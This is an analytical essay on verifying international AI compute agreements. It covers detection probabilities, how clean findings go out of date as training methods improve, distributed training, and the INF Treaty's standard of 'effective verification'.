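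The share of listed sites that inspectors must visit depends heavily on how widely the state has spread its chips. They need to visit only 11% of the list if it uses twenty sites, but 90% if it puts everything in one hall. Sampling therefore works best against dispersed stocks, which are the hardest to see from above, but only if inspectors recognize violations when they visit. If they notice undeclared chips in only 70% of visits to violating sites, the required share for five sites rises from 37% to 53%. The state must also be unable to predict the sample or move chips away from inspectors, as Iraq did with equipment on trucks.

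This calculation covers only the buildings on the list. Inspectors will never sample a building that is missing from it, and a cheating state will try to use such a building. If there is a 30% chance that all the violating sites are off the list, a sample that would otherwise have a 90% chance of success has a real d of 63%. Visiting every building on the list would raise d only to 70%.

IAEA inspectors use essentially the same calculation to decide how many fuel rods or drums to measure at a declared facility. The Agency first has to define how much missing material matters. It calls this amount a significant quantity, which is roughly enough for a state to make one bomb. It also sets a timeliness goal for how soon inspectors should detect a diversion.

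| Material | Significant quantity | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | 1 month |
| Highly enriched uranium | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 1 month |
| Plutonium in spent fuel | 8 kg | 3 months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 1 year |

The third part of the goal is a detection probability. Inspection planners have traditionally used 90% for high assurance, 50% for medium and 20% for low. If inspectors return every year, even a 20% chance of detection per inspection rises to 67% over five independent inspections. The Agency applies these percentages to declared material and has no equivalent for the undeclared plants that its broader conclusion also covers.

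An AI treaty could copy the format. State A's certificate already has a significant quantity of 100,000 H100e. The timeliness goal is harder to set. The Agency bases its deadlines on how long a state would need to turn each material into weapon parts, which is days or weeks for plutonium metal and about a year for low-enriched uranium. Chips need no conversion, so the deadline would have to come from the length of a training run, and three months is a lenient deadline if the hidden stock is large.

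### Searching without a list

A verifier who has no list must search an area, and the theory for that comes from submarine hunting. During the Second World War, the mathematician Bernard Koopman and his colleagues worked out for the US Navy how aircraft and ships should look for German U-boats. For a searcher who moves about at random, Koopman derived:

d = 1 − e^(−WL ÷ A)

A is the area to be searched, and L is the distance the searcher travels. W, the sweep width, is roughly the width of the strip in which the searcher's eyes or instruments will find the target. An aircraft with a sweep width of 10 km that flies 10,000 km covers 100,000 square kilometers, counting overlaps. If the search area is that size, the chance of finding the target is only 63%, because a random path crosses some places twice and others never. The aircraft would have to fly about 23,000 km to raise the chance to 90%.

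Analysts who scan satellite images of a country can cover the ground more methodically than a random search does, and with a perfect sensor one orderly pass would be enough. Real searches usually fall between these two cases. For compute, it matters more that the sweep width, W, depends on the target as well as the searcher. Suppose analysts have searched enough to have a 90% chance, d, of finding an ordinary data center with rows of fans on its roof. If the owner hides the fans and this halves the sweep width, d drops to 68%. If it quarters the sweep width, d drops to 44%. Analysts who had tested themselves only on ordinary data centers would still report 90%.

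Koopman also studied how to divide a limited search effort between places. Suppose analysts believe that a hidden cluster, if there is one, is 70% likely to be in State A's north, near the power stations, and 30% likely to be in the south. They search only the north, with an 80% chance of finding a cluster there, and find nothing. For this search, d was 56% for the whole country. If a cluster exists, it is now more likely to be in the south, at 68%, so the next search should concentrate there.

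A government that knows the same theory will not put its cluster near the power stations. U-boat captains adapted too, but they knew much less about the aircraft's plans than State A might learn about an international agency with a published budget and a few hundred staff. Against such an opponent, the verifier should aim for a roughly equal chance of detection everywhere and base its certificate on the value of d for the best hiding place it can think of.

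### Where would d come from?

Past cases give only a weak estimate of d, because the strongest nuclear monitoring systems have faced at most a few known attempts at serious violations, all of which they caught. Suppose there were three. A system with a d of only 37% would catch all three about 5% of the time, so three catches cannot rule out a d that low with 95% confidence. Showing with the same confidence that d is at least 90% would require 29 catches in a row.

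Smuggling provides many more cases, but they give the share of chips found, while d is the chance of exposing a whole program. Public evidence, some of it still unproven, covers nearly 300,000 H100e smuggled into China, about 45% of Epoch AI's median estimate of 660,000. If State A brought in its hidden stock in twenty shipments, each with an independent 45% chance of discovery, somebody would almost certainly find at least one. If all twenty went through the same bribed customs office, the chance of finding any might be little better than 45%. One seized shipment also would not prove that the government was involved.

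A verifier could also run trials in which a test team hides something and inspectors, who don't know what or where it is, try to find it. Baker and colleagues list this kind of adversarial testing, along with pilot programs, among the work that their technical layers still need. Trials can reveal that a search people rely on often fails. In 2015, undercover American officials got banned items past airport screeners in 67 of 70 tests.

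For hidden data centers, 29 successful trials would be expensive. By Epoch AI's rule of thumb, a cluster of 100,000 H100e costs about $3 billion, though a test of satellite analysts might need only a disused factory, some heaters and a large power connection. The conditions that keep people quiet are harder to simulate. Employees in a test know that nobody will arrest them for talking, and the test team has no secret police, no control over the customs service and little time. The detection rate in a successful test would therefore be an upper limit on d against a determined state. Failure would be more informative, because a system that can't find a test team's cluster won't find one hidden by a government.

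Most of the numbers will have to come from judgment, at least at first. MIRI, a California nonprofit that wants AI development halted, concludes in *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* that the paper's combined methods make it "highly unlikely" that an evader could keep such an operation secret. One reader might take that to mean a 2% chance of staying hidden, and another 20%. If the prior probability of a secret operation were 50%, an unsuccessful search would lower it to 2% on the first reading and 17% on the second. Weather forecasters learn to use such phrases consistently because they find out the next day whether it rained, but people who estimate the chance of finding secret data centers get almost no feedback.

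Uncertainty about d also lowers confidence. Suppose an expert thinks d is equally likely to be 50% or 95%. The average chance of a miss is then 27.5%, nearly all of it from the case where d is 50%. An empty search would divide the odds by less than 4, compared with 20 if d were known to be 95%.

### How much compute could China divert?

The most specific public estimate comes from *AI 2040*, a scenario published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. It recommends that the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence until 2040. Without a deal, the group expected superintelligence in 2030. Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of the scenario, explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* that the two countries would jointly control the supply of new chips, locate the existing ones and move nearly all of them to data centers that both sides audit. The plan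 depends on how many chips either country could withhold.

The group estimates with 80% confidence that China could obtain between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute without the United States getting unambiguous evidence of a violation. The estimate assumes that China starts diverting chips one year before the deal and does so competently, and that the United States carries out the plan's policies just as competently.

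In the scenario, the world has about 200 million H100e at the start of 2029. The interval runs from 200,000 to 2.8 million H100e, and the storyline gives the covert project about 500,000, all above the limit in State A's certificate. If the 20% outside the interval splits evenly between the two ends, the estimate gives a rough value for d. A diversion of more than 1.4% would have about a 90% chance of producing unambiguous evidence, and one of less than 0.1% would have at most a 10% chance. A stock of 100,000 H100e would be 0.05% of the total, so it would fall in the second group, and a clean search would lower a prior of 50% to only about 47%.

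That is less damning than it looks, because the estimate covers only China's acquisition of the chips, and the verifier would have further chances to detect them once they were running. One member of the group wrote that a project of the size in the storyline would very likely be detected even without new tools such as better lie detectors, though the group was less sure of this. The estimate also leaves out ambiguous evidence, which could give the United States reason to suspect cheating even if it found nothing unambiguous. Under Bayes' rule, if a suspicious gap in a company's records is three times as likely in a cheating state as in an honest one, finding it triples the odds that the state is cheating.

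Other evidence makes the estimate look optimistic. Alexander explains that giant data centers are hard to hide and that investigators can trace the remaining chips through the customer records of companies like Nvidia and TSMC. But Huawei got its dies from TSMC under another company's name, and a year of arguing over Megaspeed's records has not settled where its chips are. If Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggling is right, the smuggled chips for which there is no public evidence made up about 1.6% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, slightly more than the top of the AI Futures Project's range. The comparison is not quite fair, since those chips went to many private buyers over several years, under weaker rules than the plan proposes. But that is the United States' record so far, and the estimate assumes that it will do much better.

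The estimate is a share of the world's compute, but Alexander applies it to China's alone, writing that the United States could be confident that at least 98.5% of China's chips were at audited sites. China had only about 9% of the world's compute at the end of 2025. At that share, 1.4% of the world's compute would be about 15% of China's.

The group's best guess is that a covert project would have about a 10% chance of reaching the level of top human experts by 2040 without detection. The group says it still has substantial uncertainty, that many of its members had different intuitions about covert projects while they were writing, and that further work could improve the analysis a good deal. The 10% estimate can't be used as 1 − d, because it combines the chance of staying hidden with the chance of succeeding on so little compute.

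One reader, commenting online on the AI Futures Project's announcement of the scenario, thought espionage was over 70% likely to uncover a covert project with 100,000 hidden chips. The reader favored destroying most of the world's chip industry and was not much afraid of such a project. Its 100,000 chips would be close to the stock in State A's certificate. With d at 70%, a prior of 10% would fall to about 3%, and a prior of 50% would fall to 23%, which is still too high for the verifier to sign.

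## How fast does a clean finding go out of date?

A clean search result is most informative on the day the search ends, because State A could start a hidden program the next day. Even if it doesn't, better chips and training methods keep reducing the hardware such a program would need, so a stock too small to matter this year may be large enough in two years. The state may also learn to spread its chips over more, smaller sites. Of these changes, improvement in training methods is probably the fastest, and it is the hardest to measure.

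### A program that starts after the search

Suppose a search has lowered the probability that State A has a hidden program to 2%. Suppose also that in any year there is a 5% chance that a state without a program starts one. If nobody searches again, the probability after t years is:

1 − 0.98 × 0.95^t

That gives a probability of 7% after one year and 24% after five. The probability passes 10%, the most that State A's sample certificate allows, after about 20 months. If the search had lowered the probability only to 8%, it would pass 10% within about five months.

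Regular searches slow this down. If the verifier searches once a year with a detection probability (d) of 50% and never finds anything, the probability settles at about 5% just after each search and climbs back to 10% just before the next. As long as d is larger than the yearly chance of a new program, the long-run peak is:

peak = yearly chance of a new program ÷ d

A yearly search with a d of 50% is therefore only just good enough for the certificate. With a d of 25%, the probability would peak at 20% and would still be about 16% right after each search.

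The calculation assumes that a program missed one year is as likely as any other to be found the next, but a program that has escaped one search is probably well hidden. Suppose that half of all programs are in places the verifier's methods never reach, and that the first search always finds the other half. A new program still has a 50% chance of discovery, but after five clean years the probability that a hidden program exists is about 15% instead of 5%, and after ten years it is 27%. The verifier would therefore do better to vary its methods than to repeat the same search.

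The 5% figure is invented and far too high for most states. Baker counts seven members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty that pursued nuclear weapons. Spread over about five decades and some 190 states, that is less than 0.1% per state per year. At that rate, a 2% probability would barely change in five years. The United States and China have more reason to cheat on an AI agreement than most of those states had to build a bomb, and they would be much more likely to cheat if relations broke down. Arms control agreements often end early. Scott Alexander points out in Astral Codex Ten that the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years.

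A new program could also move quickly if the state already had the chips. xAI fitted out a data center in about four months, and Ostrovsky's *What you need to know about AI energy use* puts its capacity at 140 MW, slightly more than 100,000 H100s need. A training run the size of Grok 4's would add another three months. The whole project would take about seven months, so it could start just after one annual search and finish before the next. Acquiring the chips would take much longer if inspectors were watching the factories, so chip accounting is probably the best way to keep the yearly chance of a new program low.

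### The same capability from less hardware

A hidden cluster gets easier to power as chips improve. Leading chips do about 40% more computation per watt each year, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*. (The same page gives a doubling time of 2.7 years, which is only 29% a year.) At 40%, computing capacity that needs 130 MW today would need about 47 MW in three years, and analysts would have a smaller substation and fewer cooling units to notice.

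AI compute also gets cheaper. Epoch AI estimates that since 2023, the average dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 49% more performance each year, with a 90% confidence interval of 36 to 66%. A cluster that costs $3 billion now would cost about $900 million in three years if everything else in it became cheaper at the same rate. But performance per dollar hardly changed from 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell chips, so a verifier that adjusted its limits by the average trend could be far off in any particular year.

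Better chips reduce the power and money that a hidden program needs, but it still needs the same amount of compute, measured in H100e. Better training methods reduce that amount. Researchers call this algorithmic progress, although it includes better training data, and they measure it by how much less compute developers need each year to reach the same capability.

Estimates of the rate of algorithmic progress vary widely. *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a 2024 study that found two- to sixfold progress a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares three estimates of roughly three- to fourfold. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho gives a best guess of tenfold, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and 50-fold, and says his guess might change from day to day. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually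 be 60× per Year* gets 60-fold from a weighted average and 16-fold from the median of the same data.

This table applies some of these rates to a training run that needs 100,000 H100e for three months today. The power column also assumes that chips become 40% more efficient each year.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | H100e needed after one year | After three years | Power after three years | Years until one H100e is enough |
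|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold (low end of Ho's range) | 50,000 | 12,500 | 5.9 MW | 17 |
| 3-fold | 33,000 | 3,700 | 1.8 MW | 10 |
| 10-fold (Ho's best guess) | 10,000 | 100 | 0.05 MW | 5 |
| 50-fold (high end of Ho's range) | 2,000 | 1 | Under 0.001 MW | 3 |

In the second row, a program that now needs as much power as roughly 100,000 homes could run on the supply of a large office building. In the third, it would fit in a few server racks. The rows' estimates are still fairly close after one year, but after three they differ by a factor of more than ten thousand, so nobody can responsibly say how much hidden compute would matter in 2029.

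The lower rows deserve some suspicion. Ho points out that a tenfold yearly improvement would make DeepSeek-V3 a million times more efficient to train than GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier, although the two models are not very different in design. The estimates are rough partly because developers often don't disclose how much compute they used, and partly because tests become too easy within a few years, which leaves researchers few models to compare over a long period. Many estimates also assume that every company has equally good methods at any given time. Relaxing that assumption could make the rate in one of Ho's papers up to nine times slower. But most estimates leave out much of the progress in post-training, the work done on a model after its main training run, so they could also be too low.

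MIRI's figure comes closest to what a verifier needs because it measures how quickly others can match a capability that somebody has already reached, which is mostly what a hidden project would be doing. But developers can also train a model to do well on tests without making it equally good at real work. The compute needed for the real capability then falls more slowly than the test scores suggest.

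Better data probably explains much of the progress. In distillation, for example, developers train a small model on the outputs of a larger one. DistilBERT, an early case, kept 97% of the larger model's abilities with 3% of the training compute. A hidden project would need access to a better model to use this method, so its progress would depend partly on what the declared developers released.

Some improvements may also help small projects less than large ones. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* gives the example of a method that halves the compute needed for a tiny run but cuts it a thousandfold for a very large one. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 88% of the gains it estimates between 2017 and 2023 to two changes of this kind: the switch to the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, and a better balance between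 model size and training data. If that pattern continues, a small hidden cluster will not get the full benefit of methods developed for huge ones. This would help a verifier, but it is rather uncertain, because the 2025 paper's experiments stopped at 10¹⁸ FLOP and it extends their results to runs 100,000 times larger. A hidden cluster of 100 H100e would do about 5 × 10²³ FLOP in three months, which is more than the largest of those runs.

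The table also counts only the final training run. Ostrovsky notes that companies use several times as much compute on experiments and failed attempts as on the final run. A hidden project that copied published methods could skip many of these, but one that tried to get ahead of the declared developers would need a larger stock than the table shows.

Running a finished model takes far less hardware than training it. Barnett (2026) notes in *The Closing Window* that a model that needs 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train may run on only a few. The price of running a model at a given level of performance has also been falling five- to tenfold a year, according to *The Price of Progress* (2025). If a state had already stolen or secretly trained a dangerous model, a certificate that limited it to 100,000 H100e would give little reassurance about how it could use the model.

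### Spreading the chips out

*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) finds that developers could train large models across many small sites, which weakens any rule that applies only to clusters above a certain size. As distributed training improves, a search for large buildings therefore becomes weaker evidence for a clean finding, even if State A never buys another chip.

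Dispersal is expensive, however. Rahman estimates that a run about a fiftieth the size of Grok 4's would cost about three times as much as it would in a single data center. A run ten times larger than that would need more than a hundred times as much spending on hardware. Dispersal costs less if each site can be larger, which is a reason to keep the size limit low. These estimates come from a simulation, and the largest published dispersed run used about a thousandth of Grok 4's compute, so the cost at frontier scale could be higher or lower than Rahman expects.

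Rahman recommends four countermeasures and rates how well each would work:

| Countermeasure | Against private groups | Against states |
|---|---|---|
| Chip registry with location checks | High | Medium |
| Whistleblower programs | High | Low |
| Cluster limits that count memory as well as speed | Medium | Medium |
| Inspections at short notice | Medium | Medium |

A registry helps here because an inefficient operation needs more chips in total and so has more to hide. Limits on memory would not prevent dispersed training, but Rahman estimates that they would raise its cost by about half and require roughly five times as many sites for a model of the same quality. More sites need more staff, any of whom might talk. Inspectors who find one site may also find evidence that leads to the others, though Rahman advises them to inspect suspected sites at the same time, because the remaining sites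 could continue without the one they found. Such inspections have a precedent in the last arms treaty between the United States and Russia, which let each country inspect the other's nuclear facilities up to 18 times a year.

Researchers disagree about monitoring internet traffic. Barnett suggests that internet providers could look for suspicious patterns of data transfer, but concedes that a competent state might defeat this. Rahman rates it very ineffective even against private groups, and rejects limits on the speed of ordinary internet connections because they would burden everyone else. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes a narrower version, used at declared sites, as promising. Inspectors would limit how much data could enter or leave a group of chips, so the chips could still answer users' questions but could not efficiently join a larger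 training run.

Only the right-hand column of the table matters for a certificate about a state, and nothing in it is rated above medium. Rahman thinks the measures would be strong enough in combination, with help from intelligence agencies. That is plausible, but a government that can intimidate its engineers can weaken several of the measures at once.

### A fixed danger or a moving one?

Whether hardware trends make a clean finding out of date depends on what the parties fear. If they fear a particular capability, such as a model that could help an amateur make a biological weapon, the number of chips needed for it falls every year. Barnett takes this view and extends it to models that could do much of the work of building more dangerous successors. Certification then becomes steadily harder and eventually impossible. Barnett expects limits on compute to stop working if a single consumer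 chip is ever enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model. Alexander puts that point earlier, when hardware that an academic laboratory might own is enough, because any state could then be hiding a few scattered machines.

If the parties mainly fear that a rival will gain a decisive lead, the important measure is how far a hidden project lags behind the declared ones, and time may help the verifier. A hidden stock of 100,000 H100e now equals about 7% of the largest data center's capacity. It would equal less than 3% of the capacity of Meta's Hyperion site, which Epoch AI expects to have 3.7 million H100e by January 2028. If frontier training runs kept growing fivefold a year, they would be 125 times larger in three years, while a hidden stock of fixed size could do no more computation than before. But training runs have been growing faster than the supply of chips, which can't continue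 indefinitely.

The AI Futures Project built its *AI 2040* scenario around the second view. According to one reply in the discussion of *Plan A*, the group's list of open questions about the scenario, algorithms spread to covert projects but compute does not. The plan therefore lets declared developers add compute while heavily restricting new algorithms. The group's best guess is that a project with a tenth of the compute would take six times as long to get through the period when AI systems rapidly improve their successors, with an 80% interval of 3.5 to 8 times. Alexander reports that a state with 1.5% of its compute hidden would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

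A hidden project might narrow the gap by stealing or distilling a declared model, and *Plan A* lists both as problems that need more work. More importantly, if an agreement halted frontier training, a hidden project with improving methods would gain on the declared developers every year, and both views would then lead to the same conclusion.

The fixed view seems the safer basis for a certificate. A model that can help design a pathogen remains dangerous even if someone else has a better one, although the better one might help with vaccines. The relative view is more reasonable for military competition, provided that the declared side turns its lead into defenses. A certificate could report on both, but the parties would have to agree on which capability they fear before anyone could estimate how many chips it requires.

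### Keeping a finding current

Barnett proposes lowering the limits as training methods improve. If the compute needed for training fell threefold a year, State A's limit of 100,000 H100e would have to drop to about 33,000 after one year. The combined error in State A's chip balance was about 46,000 H100e, which is larger than the new limit, so the verifier could no longer tell a violation from a bookkeeping mistake. It would need better records before it could use a stricter limit.

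Another option is to start with a very low limit. Rahman describes a 2025 draft agreement by researchers at MIRI that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, a five-hundredth of the Grok 4 run, and require registration of any cluster larger than 16 H100s. If progress were threefold a year, developers using that much compute would need between five and six years to match Grok 4. If it were tenfold, they would need less than three. The limit could stay the same until then. The drawback is that inspectors would have to deal with a great many small businesses and university departments.

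The parties could also try to slow the progress itself. Barnett argues that an agreement would probably need some restrictions on research to last more than a few months, and suggests that inspectors track leading researchers and interview them about their work. Few people can advance the frontier, so a government that recruited many of them for a secret project might attract attention. But a state could do this research in a classified laboratory closed to inspectors, and the verifier would then have to certify that the state had no undeclared research as well as no undeclared chips. Research leaves even less physical evidence than training does. If AI systems could do the research, tracking researchers would be much less useful.

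Limiting only the publication of new methods would be easier to check, since anyone can see whether a company has published a paper. It would slow down states that depend on other people's results, but not those with strong laboratories of their own. The limit would also have to start early, because a published method can't be made secret again. Barnett classes algorithmic progress as almost impossible to reverse for this reason.

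Slower progress would make a large difference. Rahman assumes that under a strict agreement, training methods would improve by 50% a year. The run that needs 100,000 H100e today would then need about 30,000 in three years, compared with 100 at Ho's best guess. However, slower progress also makes long training runs more worthwhile. When everything is improving quickly, a developer who starts later with better hardware, better methods and more money will overtake one who started too early. Rahman uses a formula for the longest run that makes sense:

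longest run = 1 ÷ (hardware growth + software growth + spending growth)

The growth rates are the natural logarithms of the yearly factors. With yearly factors of 1.37 for hardware, 3 for software and 3.5 for spending, they sum to about 2.67, so the longest sensible run is 1/2.67, or about 0.37 years (four and a half months). Under the strict agreement, with factors of 1.06, 1.5 and 1.03, it is about two years. In two years, roughly 12,000 H100e could do as much computation as 100,000 do in three months. But a two-year run would have to go undetected through two annual searches. If each had an independent 50% chance of finding it, the combined chance would be 75%.

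*Plan A* suggests encouraging algorithms that work well only at large scale, since these would help declared projects but not hidden ones. However, researchers would first need to learn how to identify these algorithms without very expensive tests.

Most chips already sold cannot report their location. Destroying old ones in front of inspectors would permanently remove them from the stock that inspectors must account for, and companies might accept this for chips they were about to replace anyway. Epoch AI found that a leading chip's last frontier model typically appears 3.9 years after the chip's release, which for the H100, released in 2022, would be about now. But old chips still work, and companies stop using them because newer ones are cheaper to run. If an agreement restricted new chips, the old ones would keep their value for longer, and better training methods would make each of them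 more useful to someone hiding them. Retirement would also cover only the chips that owners declared. Its main benefit would be to leave inspectors with fewer chips to track and fewer places where a chip could plausibly have been lost.

A certificate should have an expiry date. If the parties agreed that it would lapse once the compute needed for the capability they fear had halved, it would last a year if methods improved twofold a year, less than eight months at threefold and less than four months at tenfold. At the faster rates, a certificate covering a whole calendar year could be out of date before the verifier finished writing it. The parties could set the limit on undeclared compute at half of what they could tolerate, so that the certificate would still be meaningful when it expired.

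Automatic expiry would also make it easier for the verifier to stop vouching for a state. Withdrawing a finding looks like an accusation, even when the reason is a war that keeps inspectors out, as in Ukraine. If every certificate expired on a fixed date, the verifier would only have to not renew it. The verifier could shorten how long certificates last after a breakthrough in training methods or a loss of access.

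Rahman describes a proposal for chips that work only while they hold a valid license, which an authority would have to renew periodically. If such chips went missing, they would stop working when their licenses ran out, so a clean finding about them would become more reliable with time. No current AI chip has this feature, and engineers could add it only to chips with suitable built-in software, so chips that a state hid before the agreement would probably keep working.

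## How much hidden compute could an agreement tolerate?

An agreement could tolerate a hidden stock of AI chips if the other parties would probably find it and could respond before its owner did anything dangerous with it. American officials applied this test to Soviet missiles in the 1980s and called it "effective verification". The test doesn't set a single limit on hidden compute, because the limit depends on what the parties fear, how fast training methods improve and how quickly governments act.

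### From "adequate" to "effective"

In the 1970s, US officials asked whether they could verify a treaty "adequately". According to the Congressional Research Service (1982), they expressed adequacy as a level of confidence on a five-step scale from high to very low. The service also distinguishes monitoring, which means collecting data on what the other side is doing, from verification, which means deciding what the data show, whether a violation matters and how to respond.

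The Reagan administration thought the old standard too lax and spoke of "effective" verification instead. Paul Nitze, Reagan's arms control adviser, defined the term during Senate hearings on the 1987 INF Treaty, in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 km. He said that if the other side exceeded the limits "in any militarily significant way", the United States should detect it in time to respond and deny the cheater any benefit (quoted in Hafemeister 2005, *Presidential Report to the Congress*).

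Nitze accepted that smaller violations might escape detection. In a speech of December 1987, reprinted in the CIA's *DDCI Statement Before the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence* (1988), he said that nobody could guarantee that the Soviet Union had no hidden missile. Only inspections at any time and place, with no right of refusal, would offer any hope of such a guarantee, and the United States did not want Soviet inspectors to have the same right on American soil. But hidden missiles would be of little use unless the Soviets tested them, trained crews and maintained bases, all of which the United States could detect. Nitze told the Senate a month later that the Soviets could therefore keep a significant secret force only "at great cost and risk", as Belcher (1988) reported in *INF treaty safeguards unprecedented*.

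The Senate approved the treaty, though not everyone was reassured. The Soviets had declared 650 medium-range missiles, and Senator Jesse Helms cited US military intelligence data suggesting that they could have up to 300 more. The Heritage Foundation's *The Verification Issue* rejected the assumption that secret violations would bring too little advantage to matter, and said that past Soviet violations often had mattered.

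There was an omission, though a smaller one than Helms feared. In early 1990, East Germany announced it was scrapping some SS-23 missiles, which the treaty banned. The United States then learned that the Soviets had supplied 72 of them to East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Bulgaria without declaring them. It concluded that Moscow had negotiated in bad faith and had probably broken the treaty. By then the Soviets were well on the way to destroying the 1,846 missiles they had declared, and the US government still judged that the treaty had made the West safer. A certificate that the Soviets had declared everything would have been misleading, but the treaty had achieved its main purpose.

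In 1992, Secretary of State James Baker added a second requirement, that verification should reveal "patterns of marginal violations" that pose no immediate risk. One unreported missile might be a clerical error, but a series of them could be an early sign of a larger plan.

### Seven inspections or three

How much uncertainty to accept is a political decision, as negotiations over a ban on all nuclear tests showed in early 1963. Seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so inspectors would need to visit the sites of some suspicious tremors. The United States wanted seven visits a year and the Soviet Union offered three.

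SIPRI's *The politics of verification*, a chapter of a 1985 book by the physicist Allan Krass, describes how the two sides reached these numbers. The Americans first wanted the right to inspect any tremor they could not identify. They later asked for 20 visits a year, then eight, then seven, and would privately have settled for six. The Soviets went from accepting none to accepting three. The Americans insisted throughout that the number was a technical question, while the Soviets called it political.

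The Soviets seem to have been right about that. Suppose 100 unexplained tremors occur in a year, ten of them are secret tests, and inspectors choose sites at random. Seven visits would have a 53% chance of finding the site of at least one test, and three visits a 27% chance. A seismologist can calculate these odds but can't say which are good enough. According to Daley, each number proposed in the real negotiations reflected how much uncertainty a government was willing to accept. A growing number of American experts thought that even three visits would deter cheating.

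The two sides also disagreed about how inspections would work, so the gap between them was wider than the difference in numbers. The treaty they signed later that year did not cover underground tests, so both sides could continue them without inspections.

Some politicians who demand more inspections don't want a treaty at all. According to the preface to Krass's book, arguments about verification often conceal disagreements about whether arms control is desirable. But governments can also accept too much uncertainty. In 1976 the US arms control agency defended the ban on biological weapons, which has almost no verification, partly by arguing that such weapons were of doubtful use. The US had misjudged what the Soviet Union would consider worth building in secret. The Soviets already had an enormous hidden biological weapons program underway, which Russia acknowledged in 1992.

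### Applying the test to compute

Most of Nitze's reassurance does not carry over to AI. A missile force needs flight tests and bases, but the owner of a hidden cluster can train and test a model indoors. The chips are useful from the first day, though they wear out. One reader of the AI Futures Project's scenario estimated that they typically last about five years of use, so a hidden stock would shrink unless the state could replace them.

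A hidden stock is tolerable if:

time to reach the dangerous capability > time to detect + time to respond

At a third of its peak speed, one H100e does about 2.1 × 10²² FLOP a year. If training methods do not improve, then:

largest tolerable stock = compute needed ÷ (2.1 × 10²² × years to detect and respond)

Suppose the parties fear a model that would take ten times as much compute to train as Grok 4, or 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, which is about 240,000 chip-years. Inspectors search State A once a year, and each search has a 70% chance of finding a hidden stock. If the searches are independent, two of them have a 91% chance of finding it, so the parties allow two years for detection. They allow another year to confirm the finding and act on it. The largest tolerable stock is then 240,000 ÷ 3, or 80,000 H100e. State A's sample certificate allows 100,000, which would be too many unless the parties could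 detect and respond within about 2.4 years.

If methods improve, State A can get by with less hardware by waiting before it trains. If they improve threefold a year, its best plan is to wait two years and one month, then train for eleven months with methods about ten times as good. It would then need 27,000 H100e to finish within the three years. The table repeats the calculation for other rates of improvement and other delays.

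| Yearly fall in compute needed | 2 years to detect and respond | 3 years | 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 120,000 H100e | 80,000 | 48,000 |
| 1.5-fold | 120,000 | 78,000 | 35,000 |
| 3-fold | 80,000 | 27,000 | 2,900 |
| 10-fold | 15,000 | 1,500 | 15 |

If each search had only a 50% chance of success, the parties would need four searches to pass 90%, so the five-year column would apply. Searches this poor reduce the tolerable stock by about half when methods improve slowly, and make it too small to verify when methods improve quickly.

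These figures leave out failed runs and experiments, which would increase the compute State A needs and so the stock that others could tolerate. They also assume that State A starts from nothing. If it had stolen a good model, it would need less.

One year may be too short for the response. Hafemeister recalls that in 1987, six US government agencies split three to three on whether the Soviet Union had probably exceeded an agreed limit on the size of underground nuclear tests. President Reagan broke the tie by accusing the Soviets of a "likely" violation. His successor withdrew the charge in 1990, after the US had taken measurements at the Soviet test site and better accounted for the local geology. It had taken three years to settle whether there was a violation to respond to. Evidence about hidden chips could be just as ambiguous.

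Even clear evidence of a violation may not lead to action. The Heritage Foundation's *A Positive Compliance Regime for the INF Treaty* complained that the United States had failed since 1961 to react effectively to Soviet violations, and that the new treaty contained no penalties. Heritage distrusted the treaty, but it found a real gap in Nitze's test, which works only if somebody is ready to respond. An AI agreement could speed up the response by settling in advance what counts as a serious breach and what happens next, as Daley recommends.

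The response also has to suit the violation. The honest parties could cut off State A's chip supply, threaten to destroy the hidden site, or restart frontier training on their own declared chips. Restarting training would keep them ahead only if they have many more chips than the hidden project.

### What could 500,000 hidden chips achieve?

The AI Futures Project relies on such a lead in *AI 2040*. Roughly half of the scenario's 200 million H100e are used for AI research in 2029, so China's hidden 500,000 H100e equal about 1/200 of the compute everyone else uses for research. The group argues that because compute is a key driver of progress, the hidden project would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

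The scenario pauses AI development in 2030, about a year before an unrestricted race would have produced superintelligence. A reader calculated that the hidden project would not get there until around 2044, and asked why it would need more than ten years to do one year of work. A member of the group replied that the hidden project has far less compute.

The group's other estimates provide a check on this. Its best guess is that a project with a tenth of the compute would take six times as long to get through the period of rapid AI improvement. If the same relationship held down to a two-hundredth of the compute, one year of work would take about 60 years, or between 18 and 120 at the ends of the group's 80% interval. This extrapolates a long way from a rough estimate, but it suggests that "more than a decade" is not excessive on the group's own assumptions. Most of the objections are to those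 assumptions.

One objection is that the plan requires developers to publish their research, so a hidden project could learn about new algorithms without having to discover them. The group replies that this is why its plan favors adding chips over improving algorithms, and that some improvements, such as large collections of training tasks and software designed for particular hardware, are hard to pass on. Publication should also discourage companies from paying for research that their rivals can use. However, Romeo Dean, who led the scenario's verification research, reportedly conceded on a podcast that slowing algorithmic progress would depend mostly on regulators.

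This reply seems reasonable for the research that regulators can see. Another reader asked what would stop the hidden project from rediscovering methods that everyone else had agreed not to use. The group's answer, that the project has too little compute, is weakest if someone finds a method that needs very little. One commenter therefore proposed using algorithmic efficiency as the plan's main warning sign, so the parties would need to reconsider the plan if last year's best model could run on ordinary hardware.

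The hidden stock may also be larger. A reader pointed out that the group's median estimate of what China could divert was 1.5 million H100e, three times the amount in the storyline. A group member replied that this estimate does not yet account for detection. According to Timewell, the group was still revising its supplements in late September, so the figures may differ between versions.

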